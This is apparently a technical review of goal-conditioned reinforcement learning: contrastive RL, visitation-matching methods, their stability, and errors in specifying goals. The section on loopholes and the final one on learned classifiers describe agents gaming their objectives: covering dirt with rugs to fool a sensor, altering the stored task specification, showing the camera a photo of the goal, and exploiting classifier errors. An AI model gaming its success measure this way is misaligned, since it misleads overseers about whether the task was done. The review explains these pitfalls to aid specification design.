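Apart from the constant (1−γ), the right-hand side is an expected return in which the reward for being in state s is ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), the similarity between the state's embedding and the goal's. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An agent that follows the critic's scores therefore maximizes similarity to the goal, summed over time, whether or not it has ever reached the goal.

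The assumption cannot hold exactly in most cases, because the average of different unit vectors has length less than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues show that a weaker condition holds if the embeddings have many dimensions and training has spread them evenly over all directions. The two sides then point the same way but differ in length by a constant factor, which does not affect the choice of action.

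The second theorem explains why the agent does not get stuck in the first place that resembles the goal. At the start of training, the embeddings of all states are nearly the same, so every state is similar to the goal. The theorem describes what happens to the states the agent visits under the following conditions:

- the goal does not occur in the data, and its embedding stays fixed
- every other embedding starts as the same multiple of ψ(g) plus independent random noise
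- the embeddings have many dimensions, the batches are large and the learning rate is small

Under these conditions, with high probability, the similarity of all visited states to the goal falls to zero.

This happens because each update adds a little of the positive sample's embedding and subtracts a weighted average of the embeddings in the batch. These embeddings all have the same component in the goal's direction, so that component cancels out of the update and stays unchanged. The rest of the embedding grows as it aligns with its positive sample, and the algorithm then scales the whole embedding back to length 1. If the component towards the goal is 0.9 and the update stretches the embedding to a length of 1.05, rescaling leaves 0.9/1.05 = 0.857. Over many updates, the component shrinks to nothing. Training therefore removes a component that does not help the critic tell states apart,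 because all states share it.

Together, the theorems describe a kind of optimism. The agent treats every state as a possible goal and goes where the similarity is still high, which lowers the similarity there. The researchers compare this with R-MAX, a classical algorithm for small worlds that assumes the highest possible reward in every state until it has enough data to correct the estimate. Once the agent finds the goal, it becomes a positive sample for the states that led to it, and their similarity rises. This last step is unproven, but the experiments consistently show it.

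The conditions of the second theorem are strict, and Bastankhah and colleagues concede that they may not hold in practice. For example, when the agent enters a new room, its states enter the data later than the old ones, which breaks the symmetry in the proof. Similarity still fell when they tested this in a simulated four-room maze. New states start out close to the goal's embedding, and the contrast with them pushes the old ones further away. Using a single goal was important, because when the agent aimed at a new random goal in each episode, similarity did not fall to zero everywhere, and the agent often became trapped in small regions where similarity remained slightly higher.

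### Exploration without neural networks

Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether this behaviour depends on neural networks by building a version that instead stores a separate list of 16 numbers for each state. They gave it the rules of the environment, so it did not have to learn where each action leads. It solved the four-room maze and the Tower of Hanoi disk puzzle. In the puzzle, the states the agent had visited most often became the least similar to the goal before the first success and the most similar afterwards, as the theory predicts.

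The lists of numbers (embeddings) were essential. The researchers replaced them with a table containing one independent number for each pair of states and updated it with the same contrastive objective. The agent then needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. With the embeddings, the similarities between all pairs of states depend on a limited set of shared numbers (a "low-rank" representation), so each update also changes how a state compares with many others. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for the single-network critic, although the two experiments removed the embeddings in different ways.

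In the worst case, this version has to visit every state before it finds the goal, just as R-MAX does. Bastankhah and colleagues expect neural networks to avoid this, because lowering the similarity of one state also lowers it for nearby states. They tested the idea in a continuous four-room maze, divided into 121 cells to measure coverage, and compared it with PPO using random network distillation as an exploration bonus. They then added a third coordinate that the agent could change freely but that was irrelevant to the goal, which raised the number of cells to 1,331. After 300,000 steps, the contrastive agent had visited 40% of the cells and the PPO agent 65%.

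That is an improvement, but the agent still visited 40% of the 1,331 cells, or about 530. Only 121 cells are on the level that contains both the start and the goal, so it visited at least about 410 that it had no need to enter. In the maze without the extra coordinate, it covered 90% of the cells, compared with 82% for the other agent.

The contrastive agent did better at ignoring noise. Bastankhah and colleagues made one room show a random number that changed at every step, a standard trap for agents that seek novelty. The contrastive agent visited 36% of the possible combinations of position and number, while the other agent visited 91% and spent roughly two to four times as long in that room.

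The two studies had different results for unreachable goals. In the version with stored lists, the agent explored the whole maze, then wandered at random once similarity had fallen to zero everywhere. When Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored. This may be because the stored-list agent's goal was a random embedding that matched no place in the maze, while the neural-network agent's goal was a definite place, and a neural network may keep rating nearby positions as similar to it. Neither study tested this explanation, but a designer who mistakenly specifies an unreachable goal should not count on thorough exploration.

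### Changing the embeddings by hand

If similarity to the goal acts as a reward, changing that similarity should change what the agent does. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by giving a patch of one room the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often than in an unaltered run. It often detoured through the patch even in episodes when it reached the real goal.

Because the researchers planted this false goal, the experiment does not show how often such errors arise in normal training. In another test, which comes closer to normal training, they altered no embeddings but moved the agent's starting position nearer the goal at several points during training. The agent went to the nearest region that its critic rated as similar to the goal, even when there was a shorter route to the goal itself.

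So the agent does maximize an implicit reward. Like a badly placed shaping reward, the patch draws the agent off its route even though the goal is correct. But further training normally corrects the critic, whereas it does not correct a wrong shaping reward. The patch kept attracting the agent because the researchers held its embedding fixed. In the terms used for hand-written rewards, this kind of error is closer to a learning failure than to misspecification.

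Bastankhah and colleagues also used the effect to keep the agent out of a room. They set the embeddings of all states in the room to −ψ(g), which makes the implicit reward there −1, the lowest possible value. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other ways to the goal. The researchers present this as a step towards safer exploration that relies on designing embeddings instead of rewards. But the designer still has to decide which states deserve a low value, which is the same judgement needed to write a penalty for entering the room.

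### Larger tasks and later results

The original evidence comes from four tasks in simulation. Later studies have extended the method to groups of agents, deeper networks and longer tasks.

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to fight battles modelled on the video game StarCraft II. The goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The agents shared one policy, but each acted on its own observations. In five standard battles, these teams' best average win rates during training were between 84% and 100%. Two versions of PPO for teams received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. One never won, and the other won only in the smallest battle, at a rate of 36%.

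The teams developed tactics before their first win. In one battle, they first fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy destroyed them, and later learned to stand still and shoot. Adding random noise or a bonus for varied actions to the better PPO version produced no wins in that battle. The form of the critic again made a difference. After 8 million steps, the version with two embeddings won 82% of the time, compared with 31% for one with a single network.

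When the battles had random starting positions and fighter types, the better PPO version ended with a higher average win rate than contrastive RL for teams of five, though not for teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness made the PPO agents explore more. They also split control of each simulated robot among several agents, which had to move it to a given point. The four-legged robot spent about 271 of 1,000 steps at its goal, but the humanoid spent only about 3.

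Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) report that contrastive RL with networks of up to 1,024 layers performed 2 to 50 times as well as with shallower ones on simulated movement and manipulation tasks, again without rewards or demonstrations. Some of the method's failures may therefore come from small networks rather than the objective.

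Basic contrastive RL still struggles with long tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained agents to stack cubes and to steer simulated robots through mazes. The basic method did about as well as their method, C-Slerp, on towers of two cubes, but fell behind on taller ones. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to as much as 0.999, so that the critic learns about more distant futures, did not close the gap.

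C-Slerp adds intermediate targets. It learns a rotation of the embeddings that represents a typical jump ahead in time. It estimates how many jumps away the goal is by applying the rotation repeatedly to the current state's embedding, and places that many targets along the way. The policy aims for the furthest target that the critic rates as within reach. Without the rotation, the critic would score going from A to B the same as going from B to A, and the agent did not learn in the tasks where the researchers tried this.

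With these targets, the agent learned to build a tower of eight cubes by applying forces directly to them, and a tower of five with a gripper. Its only goal was the final arrangement. Two well-known exploration methods, one of them random network distillation, found no successful state for the eight-cube task in a billion steps. Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test in two mazes, with the goal as far away as possible. C-Slerp did better than basic contrastive RL, which had some success, while three of the other four comparison methods had none. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a lot of experience, which would be expensive to collect on real robots, and they have tested it only in simulation.

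These results make it unlikely that Liu and colleagues' findings were specific to their four tasks. The results are not independent replications, however, because Eysenbach co-authored all five studies. Neither Nimonkar and colleagues nor Park and colleagues compared contrastive RL with a dense hand-written reward, so their results do not show whether it would also beat a carefully shaped reward on these harder tasks.

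## Stability and data costs

A hand-written reward function gives a state the same reward throughout training. In density-based matching, the reward depends on the ratio d_π(s)/p_g(s), and d_π changes with every policy update. The contrastive critic also changes, because places the agent has searched become less similar to the goal. Many standard algorithms assume a fixed reward, so a changing signal can make training unstable. It also makes old data harder to reuse.

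### Chasing the emptier room

If the patrol robot spends 60% of its time in room A instead of half, the reward log(p_g(s)/d_π(s)) is −0.182 in A and 0.223 in B. An ordinary algorithm holds these rewards fixed and finds the policy that collects the most, which is to stay in B. Room A then has by far the higher reward, so the next round of training sends the robot to A full-time, and it keeps switching rooms every round after that. Its divergence from the goal is 0.020 before the first round and log 2 (0.693), the maximum, after every round.

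*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) reports this oscillation in a small gridworld. The agent moved to the left half, the density model then assigned that half a high density, and the agent moved to the right half. Every density in this gridworld could be computed exactly, so estimation errors did not cause the oscillation.

Their remedy is fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side responds to the average of the other side's past actions. They fit the density model to states from all past policies, and train each new policy against the average of the past density models. In the two-room example, the average share of time in A goes from 60% to 30%, 53%, 40% and 52%. After 100 rounds it is within half a percentage point of 50%. With this averaging, the gridworld agent visited all states evenly.

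This approach has several drawbacks. The agent needs a density model, and the proof assumes that the model can represent the visitation of every possible policy exactly. The algorithm has to keep states from every round. Training produces a collection of policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode. In the two-room example, every policy after the first stays in a single room, and only the mixture is balanced. That is acceptable for exploration, which was the aim of Lee and colleagues, but it works much less well for a robot that has to deliver a block on every attempt, because the collection includes policies from early in training.

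Lee and colleagues also used a simulated arm with a block to test how much the averaging matters. The agent first learned to explore and then had to find a hidden goal. Without averaging, it did about as well as ICM, an exploration method that rewards states a learned model predicts badly. With averaging, it found goals in fewer episodes. They also trained policies in simulation for a real three-fingered hand that turns a handle, and these turned it further in both directions than policies from SAC. The evidence for a difference in the total number of rotations was weaker (p = 0.046 over five training runs). For the robots, they used the latest density model instead of the average, so the convergence proof does not strictly cover these results.

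f-PG avoids the oscillation by taking small steps and estimating the density again after each batch of episodes. Suppose each update shifts the robot's time towards the room with the higher reward, by a tenth of the difference between the two rewards. The share of time in A then falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and 0.54 and settles at 0.5. With steps ten times as large, it would jump to 0.19 and then to 1. This may be one reason why f-PG's signal did poorly when Agarwal and colleagues gave it to PPO as an ordinary shaping reward.

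### What a fixed reward already costs

Training with a fixed reward is also unstable. The agent has to estimate the value of each state, the return it can expect from there, and these estimates change as the policy improves. With a sparse reward, small errors can mislead it. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, and γ = 0.99. A state 500 steps away has a value of −99.34, and moving one step closer raises the value by only 0.007, so an error of 0.01% can hide the difference.

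In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on five expert routes through a large simulated maze. They added small random errors to the values and counted how often the value fell as the robot got closer to the goal. Under the sparse reward, such drops were frequent even when the errors were tiny, and the values were noisiest far from the goal. An exact point goal gives no more guidance than the sparse reward, so it does not prevent this problem.

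Goal matching adds a problem when the agent reuses old experience. A recorded step consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. With a fixed reward function, all four stay correct as the policy changes, but in density-based matching the reward goes out of date. f-PG avoids this by discarding its data after each round, though the objective doesn't require that. Lee and colleagues ran their method on top of SAC, which reuses old steps, and calculated the reward from the latest density model. Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work a version of f-PG that can reuse old data.

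Like f-PG, PPO discards its data after each round, so compared with PPO, f-PG adds only the density estimate and its errors. Compared with SAC, it also gives up reusing old data. Keeping the reward and adding learned shaping doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, since Agarwal and colleagues point out that most learned shaping rewards also change with the policy.

### When the discriminator is too good

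GAIL and its relatives estimate the density ratio with a discriminator. Let c(s) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that state s came from the goal distribution, when half the examples come from there and half from the agent. The best possible discriminator has

c(s) = p_g(s)/(p_g(s) + d_π(s))

so c(s)/(1 − c(s)) equals p_g(s)/d_π(s), and the algorithm needs no separate density estimates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can be written in terms of the discriminator:

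JS = log 2 + ½ max over c of { E_goal[log c(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − c(s))] }

Here E_goal and E_agent are averages over the goal distribution and the agent's states. The policy minimizes this quantity while the discriminator maximizes the part in braces, which gives a min-max problem. Methods related to GAIL use other f-divergences but have the same min-max form.

In practice, these methods alternate between fitting the discriminator and holding it fixed while they train the policy on its output as an ordinary reward. Agarwal and colleagues object that this wrongly splits the min-max problem into two, since the reward depends on the policy. This is the same mistake as in the two-room example, though short rounds of policy training reduce the damage.

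A different problem arises when the agent has never been near the goal. A perfect discriminator then gives c = 0 for every state the agent visits and c = 1 for every goal state. Both averages in the braces are zero, so the divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, even if the agent moves a little closer to the goal. The gradient is therefore zero, and a better discriminator cannot help.

Real discriminators are neural networks and rarely output exactly zero. One might give a probability of 10⁻⁶ in one corner of a maze and 10⁻⁸ in another. Their logarithms differ by 4.6, a large difference in reward that may reflect only how the network extrapolates. This extrapolation can help if the output rises smoothly towards the goal. AIM tries to ensure a smooth rise by penalizing steep changes.

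Smoothing the goal helps a discriminator less than it helps f-PG. Suppose a maze has 10,000 cells and the smoothed goal spreads 1% of its probability over them. Each cell then has a probability of about one in a million, so a discriminator that learns from samples of the goal would need about a million samples for a typical cell to appear once. f-PG can instead set the goal density to ε wherever it would otherwise be zero, without sampling from the goal.

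Agarwal and colleagues note that f-PG could also use a discriminator to estimate the ratio. This would avoid the faulty split, because f-PG never assumes that the ratio is fixed. But the discriminator would still struggle to estimate the ratio when there is no overlap. GAIL's poor results in the mazes with distant goals fit this argument.

### Estimating densities in many dimensions

f-PG uses kernel density estimates instead of a discriminator. Suppose each estimate draws on the recorded states within a window that spans a tenth of the range of each variable. For a position in a maze, with two coordinates, the window covers 1% of the space. If the agent spread its time evenly, a 150-step episode would put 1.5 states in each window on average.

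The block task has seven variables, so the window covers one ten-millionth of the space. The agent would need 15 million steps to put the same 1.5 states in each window. With only 150 steps, the window would have to span about half the range of every variable, and the estimate would then be nearly the same for a block in the bin and a block beside it. Real agents visit only a small part of the space, so these figures are pessimistic, but the number of steps needed still grows quickly with the number of variables.

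For their robots, Lee and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct states. Such models can handle more variables than kernel estimates, but they take time to train and must be updated as the policy changes. Goal matching adds all of this work, because an agent with a fixed reward needs no density estimate. Contrastive RL avoids part of it because its critic learns a ratio of probabilities directly.

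### Matching on average and within one episode

A visitation distribution is an average over all the episodes a policy might produce, but a real robot runs a limited number of episodes. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether this matters. Let d_n be the share of time in each state over n actual episodes. One can average the distributions and then measure the divergence, or measure it for each possible d_n and then average:

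D(E[d_n]‖p_g) or E[D(d_n‖p_g)]

For an ordinary reward, averaging before or after computing the objective gives the same result, because the return is a weighted sum of the shares of time. For a convex divergence, the average of the divergences is at least as large as the divergence of the average, and the two objectives can have different best policies.

The patrol robot picks a room by coin toss each night. The KL divergence of its average distribution from the goal is zero, but the divergence on any single night is 0.693. Over ten nights the visits to each room begin to even out, and the expected divergence is about 0.05.

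Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from optimizing the average when only n episodes count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

where T is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and L is the steepest rate at which the objective changes with the distribution. A hundred times as many episodes reduce the limit to a tenth.

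The limit is very loose. For total variation, which never exceeds 1, it is about 13,000 for a single 150-step episode in a world with 100 states (at δ = 0.05). It also doesn't cover KL(d_π‖p_g), because the slope of KL grows without bound as the share of time in a state approaches zero. Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that the true loss may be small in a particular case. They are most concerned about policies trained in simulation and then run only once in the real world.

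A point goal measured by total variation has no such mismatch, because the divergence is 1 − p and p is an ordinary average. The mismatch affects goals that spread probability over several outcomes and divergences that are nonlinear.

Because f-PG fits a density to each episode separately, it optimizes something different from the objective in its theorems, which concern the average distribution. Let d_τ be the share of time in each state during one episode of T steps. With KL(d_π‖p_g), the weights for that episode add up to

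Σ f′(d_τ(s_t)/p_g(s_t)) = T (1 + KL(d_τ‖p_g))

Apart from discounting and errors in the density estimate, the updates therefore reduce the average divergence within single episodes. The patrol robot's owner might prefer this, because it would encourage the robot to visit both rooms every night. But balancing its time within one night may require the robot to remember where it has been, which a policy based only on the current state cannot do. Mutti and colleagues warn that such policies are not always enough for single-episode objectives, and that finding the best policy may be intractable.

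### Goal matching from stored data

Offline methods learn only from recorded data, so they cannot measure how often the current policy visits each state. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, solve this by replacing the moving density with a fixed one. Their method, GoFAR, starts from KL(d_π‖p_g). If d_O is the share of time in each state in the recorded data, then

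−KL(d_π‖p_g) ≥ E[log(p_g(s)/d_O(s))] − D_f(d_π‖d_O)

where the average is over the agent's states and D_f compares states and actions together. (This holds for any f-divergence that is never smaller than the KL divergence.) GoFAR maximizes the right-hand side. The data do not change, so the reward log(p_g(s)/d_O(s)) does not change either, and the penalty D_f keeps the agent close to behaviour in the data.

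The right-hand side still contains the agent's own distribution. Ma and colleagues remove it by switching to the dual problem, an equivalent problem with different unknowns. Instead of searching for a distribution, the algorithm searches for a value function V that minimizes

(1−γ) E[V(s_0)] + E_data[f*(R(s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))]

Here R is the fixed reward, s′ is the next state, and f*(y) is the largest value of uy − f(u) over all u. One average is over starting states and the other over recorded steps, so GoFAR can estimate both without running the policy.

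The expression inside f* is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than V(s) predicts. Once V has converged, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. GoFAR uses the χ² divergence, for which the weight is 1 plus the advantage, or zero if the advantage is below −1.

Most earlier offline methods for reaching goals alternate between updating the value function and updating the policy, which can be unstable. GoFAR finishes training the value function before it starts training the policy, so goal matching is more stable in this respect. GoFAR also does not use hindsight relabelling, which can mislead an agent that reached a state by luck.

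The main limitation is coverage, because the weights can only make recorded actions more or less likely and cannot add a route that nobody recorded. The proof assumes that every state in the goal distribution also occurs in the data, though Ma and colleagues describe this as a technical condition to avoid dividing by zero. Agarwal and colleagues write that an online version of GoFAR reduces to GAIL and needs the same overlap. Ma and colleagues report that GoFAR beat every method they compared it with, and learned to manipulate objects with a real robot hand while the others made little progress.

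### Turning visitation back into a reward

Venugopal and colleagues instead use visitation to calculate a dense reward. Their method, Occupancy Reward Shaping (ORS), learns from recorded data which states tend to follow each action. The reward is minus the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between those future states and the goal. For a point goal, that is minus the average squared distance. An action that leads to states 1 m or 3 m from the goal with equal probability gets −(1 + 9)/2 = −5, while one that always leads to a state 2 m away gets −4.

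The future states come from the behaviour in the data rather than the policy being trained, so the reward stays fixed once ORS has learned it. Venugopal and colleagues prove that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged under assumptions about the data and the environment, including that the data cover the environment well enough. In their test with noisy values, when the errors were small, the value fell on the way to the goal about a tenth as often with ORS as with the sparse reward.

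The table compares the success rates (in percent) of ORS and other offline methods on 13 simulated tasks, with eight training runs per task. GCIQL is the sparse-reward algorithm that ORS builds on. SMORE is an occupancy-matching method that uses a dual problem, as GoFAR does. Go-Fresh learns a shaping reward from a graph of how many steps separate the states.

| Method | Four-legged robot in a giant maze | Moving three cubes | Arranging a scene | Mean of 13 tasks |
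|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMORE | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Contrastive RL | 39 | 6 | 19 | 13.7 |
| GCIQL | 0 | 7 | 51 | 20.0 |
| Go-Fresh | 30 | 18 | 56 | 35.8 |
| ORS | 56 | 37 | 80 | 44.2 |

On these tasks, computing a reward from visitation worked far better than matching visitation directly. However, SMORE is only one matching method, and the comparison did not include GoFAR. Contrastive RL did well in a smaller maze (90%, against 88% for ORS) but never exceeded 19% on tasks with objects. A reward based on straight-line distance did worse than the sparse reward.

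ORS is also sensitive to a parameter of its underlying algorithm that controls how optimistic the value estimates are. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced success in the giant maze from 56% to 1%, but increased success with three cubes from 4% to 37%. The results in the table use the better value for each task. Venugopal and colleagues expect ORS to struggle with tasks such as a long combination lock, where almost every recorded future is far from the goal.

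### When the demonstrator knows more than the agent

Recorded data can also mislead an agent if the demonstrator could see something the agent cannot. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built three navigation tasks with this problem. In one of them, the short route through a maze crosses three swamp cells. At every step, each cell is active with probability 0.3, and an agent that enters an active cell is stuck for the rest of the episode. The demonstrator can see which cells are active and waits when necessary.

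Moving forward on the short route therefore looks safe in the recordings, and a contrastive critic rates it highly. An agent that cannot see the swamp gets through all three cells with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Standard contrastive RL succeeded in 34.7% of episodes and never took the longer, safe route.

The data don't show what would have happened if the demonstrator had moved forward instead of waiting. Huang and colleagues train a model to predict these missing outcomes pessimistically, treating states reached by unskilled behaviour, such as lava, as likely. The model also has to predict similar outcomes for similar actions, which keeps it from becoming too pessimistic. The critic then learns from the model's generated futures instead of the recorded ones.

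With this change, the agent always took the safe route in the swamp maze and always succeeded. Success rose from 51.3% to 91.9% in a corridor beside lava, and from 62.9% to 81.5% for a four-legged robot that had to avoid falling rocks. In the robot task, however, the new method had extra data in which the demonstrator had to cross at dangerous moments. These results are averages over five training runs, in tasks designed to have hidden information.

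Algorithms that learn from a sparse reward had the same problem. GCIQL succeeded in 51.3%, 34.7% and 61.6% of episodes on the three tasks, almost the same as standard contrastive RL. So hidden information is a problem when learning from other people's data, with or without a reward function. Huang and colleagues' remedy requires someone to collect examples of bad outcomes as well as specify the goal.

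## Specification errors that move into the goal

The experiments on f-PG, AIM and contrastive RL all assumed that the goal was correct, so they provide little evidence about the errors designers would make when choosing a goal. The eight checks that Knox and colleagues devised for reward functions can also help find errors in a goal-matching specification, which consists of a goal distribution, a divergence, and settings such as the discount factor and episode length.

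### Shaping and the parked car

An exact point goal passes the check for unsafe shaping because it contains no guidance, but a Gaussian goal fails because its logarithm is a distance reward. A similar distance reward appears in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which replaces rewards with events that the agent tries to make happen. In one test, the researchers set the probability of the event by hand to e^(−distance to the target). The agent maximizes the logarithm of this probability, which is minus the distance.

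On the check for preference order, an exact point goal ranks the parked car and the car that crashes halfway equally because neither arrives, although almost everyone would prefer the parked car.

Adding guidance makes the ranking worse. Suppose the trip is 10 km long, the car covers 1 km per step and an episode has 20 states. With a smoothed goal (ε = 0.01), KL(d_π‖p_g) is 4.61 for the parked car and 3.64 for the crashed one. The crashed car scores better because it has visited more places. A Gaussian goal also favours the crash, since the average squared distance to the destination is 100 for the parked car and about 35 for the crashed one.

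An exact point goal also ranks any two drives equally if they spend the same amount of time at the destination. If two cars both arrive at step 20 and stay there, they tie even if one scraped a row of parked cars on the way.

### A risk tolerance that nobody chose

The third check asks how much risk a specification accepts. An agent that reaches the goal at step T and stays there has a discounted share of time at the goal of

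(1−γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T

Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps and a shorter one takes 10, but on the shorter one the agent has a probability q of crashing and never arriving. With γ = 0.99, the safe route scores 0.99^20 = 0.818, and the short route scores (1 − q) × 0.99^10 = (1 − q) × 0.904. The agent therefore prefers the short route whenever q is below 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

Designers set that tolerance indirectly, through a discount factor they usually choose to make learning work. Saving k steps is worth a crash probability of up to 1 − γ^k. For 10 steps, that is 65% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.999. Shorter time steps also raise the tolerance. If the agent chooses actions ten times as often and γ stays at 0.99, the short route saves 100 steps instead of 10, and the tolerance rises from 9.6% to 63%. Without discounting, the tolerance depends on the length of the episode. It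 is 7.1% for an episode of 150 states and 1% for one of 1,000.

The sparse reward of 1 at the goal has the same tolerances, but a reward designer can subtract a penalty for crashing. On a scale where never leaving the goal is worth 1, a penalty of 10 reduces the 9.6% tolerance to about 0.8%.

An exact point goal cannot include a crash penalty. With KL(d_π‖p_g), the designer could give crashed states a goal probability of zero, but the divergence would then be infinite for every policy with any chance of crashing. If the designer instead gives them a probability of one in a million, and other non-goal states one in a hundred, the implicit reward is 9.2 lower for each step the car spends wrecked, which amounts to a hand-written crash penalty expressed as a probability.

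Under an exact point goal, staying parked scores zero, so any chance of arriving scores higher, and the objective favours setting off even if the car crashes on 99% of its trips. The seven published driving rewards that ranked crashing above staying parked have the same defect.

### Loopholes and settings

Stating a goal removes one common kind of loophole. Fu and colleagues mention a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. If the goal is a clean floor, dumping dirt only delays reaching that goal.

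Goal matching leaves other loopholes open. In Osei's gridworld for training a cleaning robot, the designer could define the goal as a state in which no cell looks dirty to the sensor. The robot could reach that goal by covering all the dirt with rugs, usually sooner than by carrying each patch to the bin. Osei proves that the total gain in the sensor's score always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number that were covered or picked up but never delivered. Osei did not test goal matching, but a goal defined by sensor readings could not distinguish the delivered patches from the others, because they all look the same to the sensor.

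Krakovna and colleagues point out that every task specification also exists physically, for example as a file on a computer, and that a capable agent might alter it. This applies equally to goal images and reward functions. An agent that judges its success through a camera could also hold a photograph of the goal in front of the lens.

Redundant attributes, which list the same requirement twice, do no harm in an exact goal because a state either meets the requirement or does not. In a Gaussian goal, they give that requirement extra weight. For example, if the goal includes the positions of both the gripper and the block, an arm holding the block 10 cm from its target is penalized twice for the same 10 cm error.

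Trial and error is probably less of a problem with goals, since a goal has fewer numbers to adjust than a hand-written reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Goal designers can still tune the smoothing, the width of a Gaussian and the tolerance for success. Some revision is legitimate, and Knox and colleagues accept it when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of the task. For example, a designer might see a robot arm holding a block above the bin and add "fingers open" to the goal, which corrects an error in how the task was specified.

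To describe its setup completely, a paper on goal matching would have to report the goal distribution, the divergence, any smoothing, the discount factor, the duration of a time step and the rule that ends an episode. As the risk example shows, each of these matters.

### What a goal leaves out and what it fixes

The remaining check is for missing attributes. Most goals describe only part of the state. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a map φ from states to goals, and the agent has reached a goal g whenever φ(s) = g. For the bin task, φ might keep the block's position and drop the arm's posture.

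States with the same φ(s) count as equally good. Lei and colleagues assume that the agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that both are about equally good starting points for other goals. This is reasonable for a robot that stands in the right place but faces the wrong way, because it can turn round. The assumption fails if φ records the position of a glass of water but not its tilt. An upright glass and an upside-down one in the same place both satisfy the goal, but the robot cannot put the spilled water back.

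Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, when they trained a real robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they trained one policy on the distance between the gripper and its correct final position, a goal that left out the cloth. The gripper moved straight to that position and did not drape the cloth, because no straight path can.

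A designer can avoid omissions by specifying the entire state, but then the goal also includes details that don't matter. Suppose the designer records the finished bin task while a mug stands at the edge of the table, and somebody later takes the mug away. No policy can match the recorded state exactly, so under an exact point goal all policies score the same, including those that never touch the block. Under a distance-based goal, policies that get closer to the recorded state still score better, but if the mug has only been pushed aside, the arm can also improve its score by moving the mug back.

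Image goals can omit relevant details and include irrelevant ones. A camera cannot show what lies behind another object, so the simulated hand described by Krakovna and colleagues could appear to grasp an object without doing so. To see the effect of irrelevant details, suppose a method compares greyscale images pixel by pixel, with brightness between 0 and 1. The images are 84 by 84 pixels, the size Singh and colleagues used, and a white block covers 100 pixels of a black table. A block in the wrong place changes 200 pixels by 1 each, for a squared difference of 200. If the lights make the whole image 0.2 brighter, the squared difference is 7,056 × 0.04 = 282. The method would therefore rate a misplaced block under the original lighting as closer to the goal than a correctly placed one under the new lighting. Learned representations can reduce this problem, but the designer does not control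 which details they keep.

A single goal state also cannot specify several acceptable outcomes. In another task from Singh and colleagues, a robot arm had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. With one goal image, the arm would have to use the same slot wherever it started. It instead learned from examples of both placements and usually chose the nearest slot.

A goal distribution that gives each slot a probability of one half can still misspecify the task, because it makes an even split the target. If 70% of episodes start near the right-hand slot, an arm that always uses the nearest slot divides the books 70 to 30, and the divergence KL(d_π‖p_g) is 0.08. The arm could lower the divergence by sometimes carrying a book to the farther slot, which no one wanted. The designer can avoid this with a map φ that sends both slots to the same goal.

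*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) describes goal states as a convenient alternative to reward design when people can easily produce an example of the finished task. For the last level of a difficult game, they may have no example. People can also produce an example that the robot cannot, such as a cup on a shelf beyond its reach. An exact point goal then gives every policy the same score, while a distance-based goal rewards the robot for getting as close as it can, which may be useless or harmful.

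Designers must also decide when the goal should hold. Fu and colleagues distinguish events that should happen at every step, at one set time, or at least once. They compared "every step" with "at least once" on two simulated robots, with five training runs for each. The average distance to the target was almost the same under both, but HalfCheetah's closest approach was 0.97 with "at least once" and 2.01 with "every step". An arm that had to throw a block to a target also got closer with "at least once" (0.25 against 0.36).

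Maximizing the share of time spent at the goal is another such choice, and it works better when a block should stay in the bin than when the robot only has to deliver a parcel once.

### Learning the goal from examples

Instead of writing a goal distribution, a designer can collect examples of success and train a classifier to recognize others. The agent's reward is usually the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is a success. This handles tasks with several acceptable outcomes, but Fu and colleagues warn that agents can exploit a classifier just as they exploit hand-written rewards. The agent searches for high-scoring states, and some of these will be unlike any in the training data and wrongly classified as successes.

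The VICE method keeps retraining the classifier with states from the current policy as negative examples. If the agent reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for the goal, VICE soon adds that state to the negatives, which lowers its score. In one test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. It ended 2.71 m from the goal on average with a classifier trained once, hardly closer than where it started, and 0.64 m away with VICE.

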